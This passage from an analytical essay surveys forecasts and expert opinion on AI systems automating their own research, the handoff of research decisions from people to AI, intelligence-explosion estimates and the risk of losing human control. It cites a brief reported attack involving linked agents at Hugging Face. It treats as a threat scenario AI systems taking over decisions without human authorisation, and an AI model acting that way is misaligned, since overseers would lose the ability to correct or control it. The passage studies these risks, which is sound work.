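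The question combines people dying with people surviving without power, so an answer of 10% doesn't show which outcome a researcher thinks is more likely. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* quotes a version that names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. This is only one way AI could bring about the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than the catastrophe itself. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Researchers may think loss of control accounts for nearly all the danger, but more probably they don't distinguish finely between the versions. Even the version about control leaves out a future in which people live comfortably while machines choose the aims of research.

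The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

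The panel is predicting its own future opinion, which could lag behind what the machines can do. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded an earlier report after criticism that it had presented such answers as plain probabilities. A larger problem for the question of human control is that a system could meet the whole definition of AGI and still do only what its owners ask, and a company could let a much weaker system choose its projects.

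The panel's next round included a rare question about who will decide whether AI systems are released. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028. Some forecasters expected governments to act late because companies would restrain themselves voluntarily.

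The American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed. They didn't count toward the survey question because Anthropic had already released both models. The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 looks closer to what the question describes. Governments may be more willing to use their power over releases than the panel expected, although being able to block a product doesn't let a government choose what the company researches next.

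Hardly any surveys cover groups of AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study of 272 experts, lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" among its risks, and nearly half the participants claimed expertise in it. But the study's questions were about catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a quiet transfer of decisions to machines might cause neither. One participant, quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, worried that if 100 or 200 agents in different countries were linked, "no one would know what was going on". The attack on Hugging Face confirmed this worry months later, even though all the agents belonged to a single company.

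### Odds on machines that build their successors

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He put the chance at 30% for 2027.

Clark bases this on public tests of the skills that AI research requires. On one test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, AI systems that trained small models achieved roughly half the improvement that human experts had. He thinks most AI research is the kind of methodical engineering that AI systems already do well.

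Clark did not expect full automation in 2027, mainly because research also takes some creativity, and he saw little sign of it in AI. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. On 20 November, however, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites Scientific American as reporting that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. If the proof holds up, Clark's doubt about creativity is weaker than it was in May. It is less clear how much Claude contributed and how much Alpöge did.

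Clark also explains why people might lose control of such a process even if each step looked safe. Suppose a method for keeping AI systems to human aims preserves 99.9% of what matters each time one system builds the next. After $n$ generations, the share that remains is

$$0.999^{n},$$

which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. People who could still judge the results might catch them after the first few generations, so the danger depends on whether they keep that ability.

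In September, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Clark, published a joint assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less, but they don't give a probability.

Their case rests partly on estimates of the return to research. This ratio must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate once AI does all the work, and they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With average values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

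This result is uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the data come from years when computing grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. They name other obstacles, such as training runs that take three months, and say they have little or no direct evidence on how much these would matter.

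The paper's best-known date is mid-2028, by which AI might complete research projects that take people months. The date is based on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Clark puts the horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. If it doubled every three months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues cite, it would reach almost four years of full-time work by June 2028. If it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, it would reach about five weeks. A forecast of months-long projects is therefore cautious compared with the recent trend, but that trend has to last more than two years for the date to be right.

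Other forecasters found very fast progress unlikely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance of AI soon making as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate danger, because people who take less part in research may lose the opportunity and expertise to notice problems. Unusually, they also discuss the direction of progress, suggesting that governments could use prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing to steer AI towards neglected diseases, among other aims. A government could steer AI towards tuberculosis in this way even if no people took part in the research.

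*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It finds that companies have handed decisions over to AI less than the other two. The paper calls the handoff complete when AI agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation, and reports that the companies expect this in 2027 or 2028.

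That date probably reflects expectations about machines' ability more than their authority. Apollo's definition requires both, but OpenAI has said that AI could improve itself "even while people remain involved". A company can expect to own a fully automated researcher without committing to let it approve a release. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude "leads" as a sign that machines are taking over high-level decisions, although people still approve the results of that work. They have a stronger case that there is pressure to hand more over to machines, because Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

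### Whether the singularity has begun

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as AI News (2025) reports. By July 2026 he was saying the singularity was here. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* also quotes Elon Musk: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

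Altman's talk of a takeoff best fits the sense of "singularity" as rapid change, out of the three senses. Musk's reason concerns ability rather than who is in charge. Neither man seems to think that people have already lost control. In the same month that Altman announced the singularity, Musk predicted that people would stop being in charge within ten years, which implies that they still were. In September Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could become too fast for people to intervene, so he also described the loss of control as a future possibility. Axios notes that people still choose research goals and validate results.

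Gary Marcus complains in The Week that none of these executives has defined the term. He denies that technology has accelerated beyond human control, and points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. He doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity, and rules one out for this decade. The rehiring is only limited support for his view, since people can take back routine work more easily than research.

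Nick Bostrom thinks people might not know when they had passed the point of no return, just as someone falling into a black hole can cross the event horizon without seeing anything change. He sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that current systems can't keep learning from experience. He compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If he is right about the point of no return, Altman's claim is hard to check by observation, but people can still test whether they are able to turn back. The pauses of 2026 tested this on a small scale, and the companies showed they could do it for a few weeks.

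Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, used "singularity" in the sense that concerns control. In a post on 22 November, prompted by the Riemann proof, he wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he added, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He expected AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor, because the remaining obstacles were know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than intelligence. But slow experiments help give people time to decide, so progress might be easier to follow than he fears.

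Unlike Altman and Musk, Wang described something that people could still prevent. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him insisting in a follow-up that "this path is not inevitable". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang did repeat Mark Zuckerberg's proposal that all laboratories spend most of their computing on serving customers and less on self-improvement. This would leave people more time, but it would also suit Meta, which has billions of customers.

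Commercial interests favour different claims. An executive who announces the singularity or warns about it makes the company's products look powerful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called such talk "made up". The employees who signed the letter on pacing AI wanted to slow the industry their careers depended on.

Researchers also disagree with one another. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews in 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and AI companies, 20 of whom ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were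 more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. Company staff may have reasons to believe in their own products, but they also see unreleased models, so the difference doesn't show which group is right. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most advanced research systems increasingly to themselves, in which case outsiders would know even less about who was making decisions.

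### Forecasts that events overtook

Recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in its survey expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts surveyed in the spring of 2026 predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before that survey ended.

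This is a good reason to expect machines to reach a given level of ability earlier than the median expert says, but it would be a mistake to move every other date forward by the same amount. A model's score can double while the same people still approve budgets, and agents that do well on fixed tests can still fail when researchers judge their work. Releases were the only decision the panel forecast directly, and governments seem to have intervened in them sooner than expected, which kept people involved.

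Forecasters could ask about the other decisions too. For example, they could predict the year when a leading AI company will first let an AI system allocate most of the company's research computing without a person's approval. Company records could settle the answer. Forecasters could also predict whether the staff would still be able to do the job themselves a year later.
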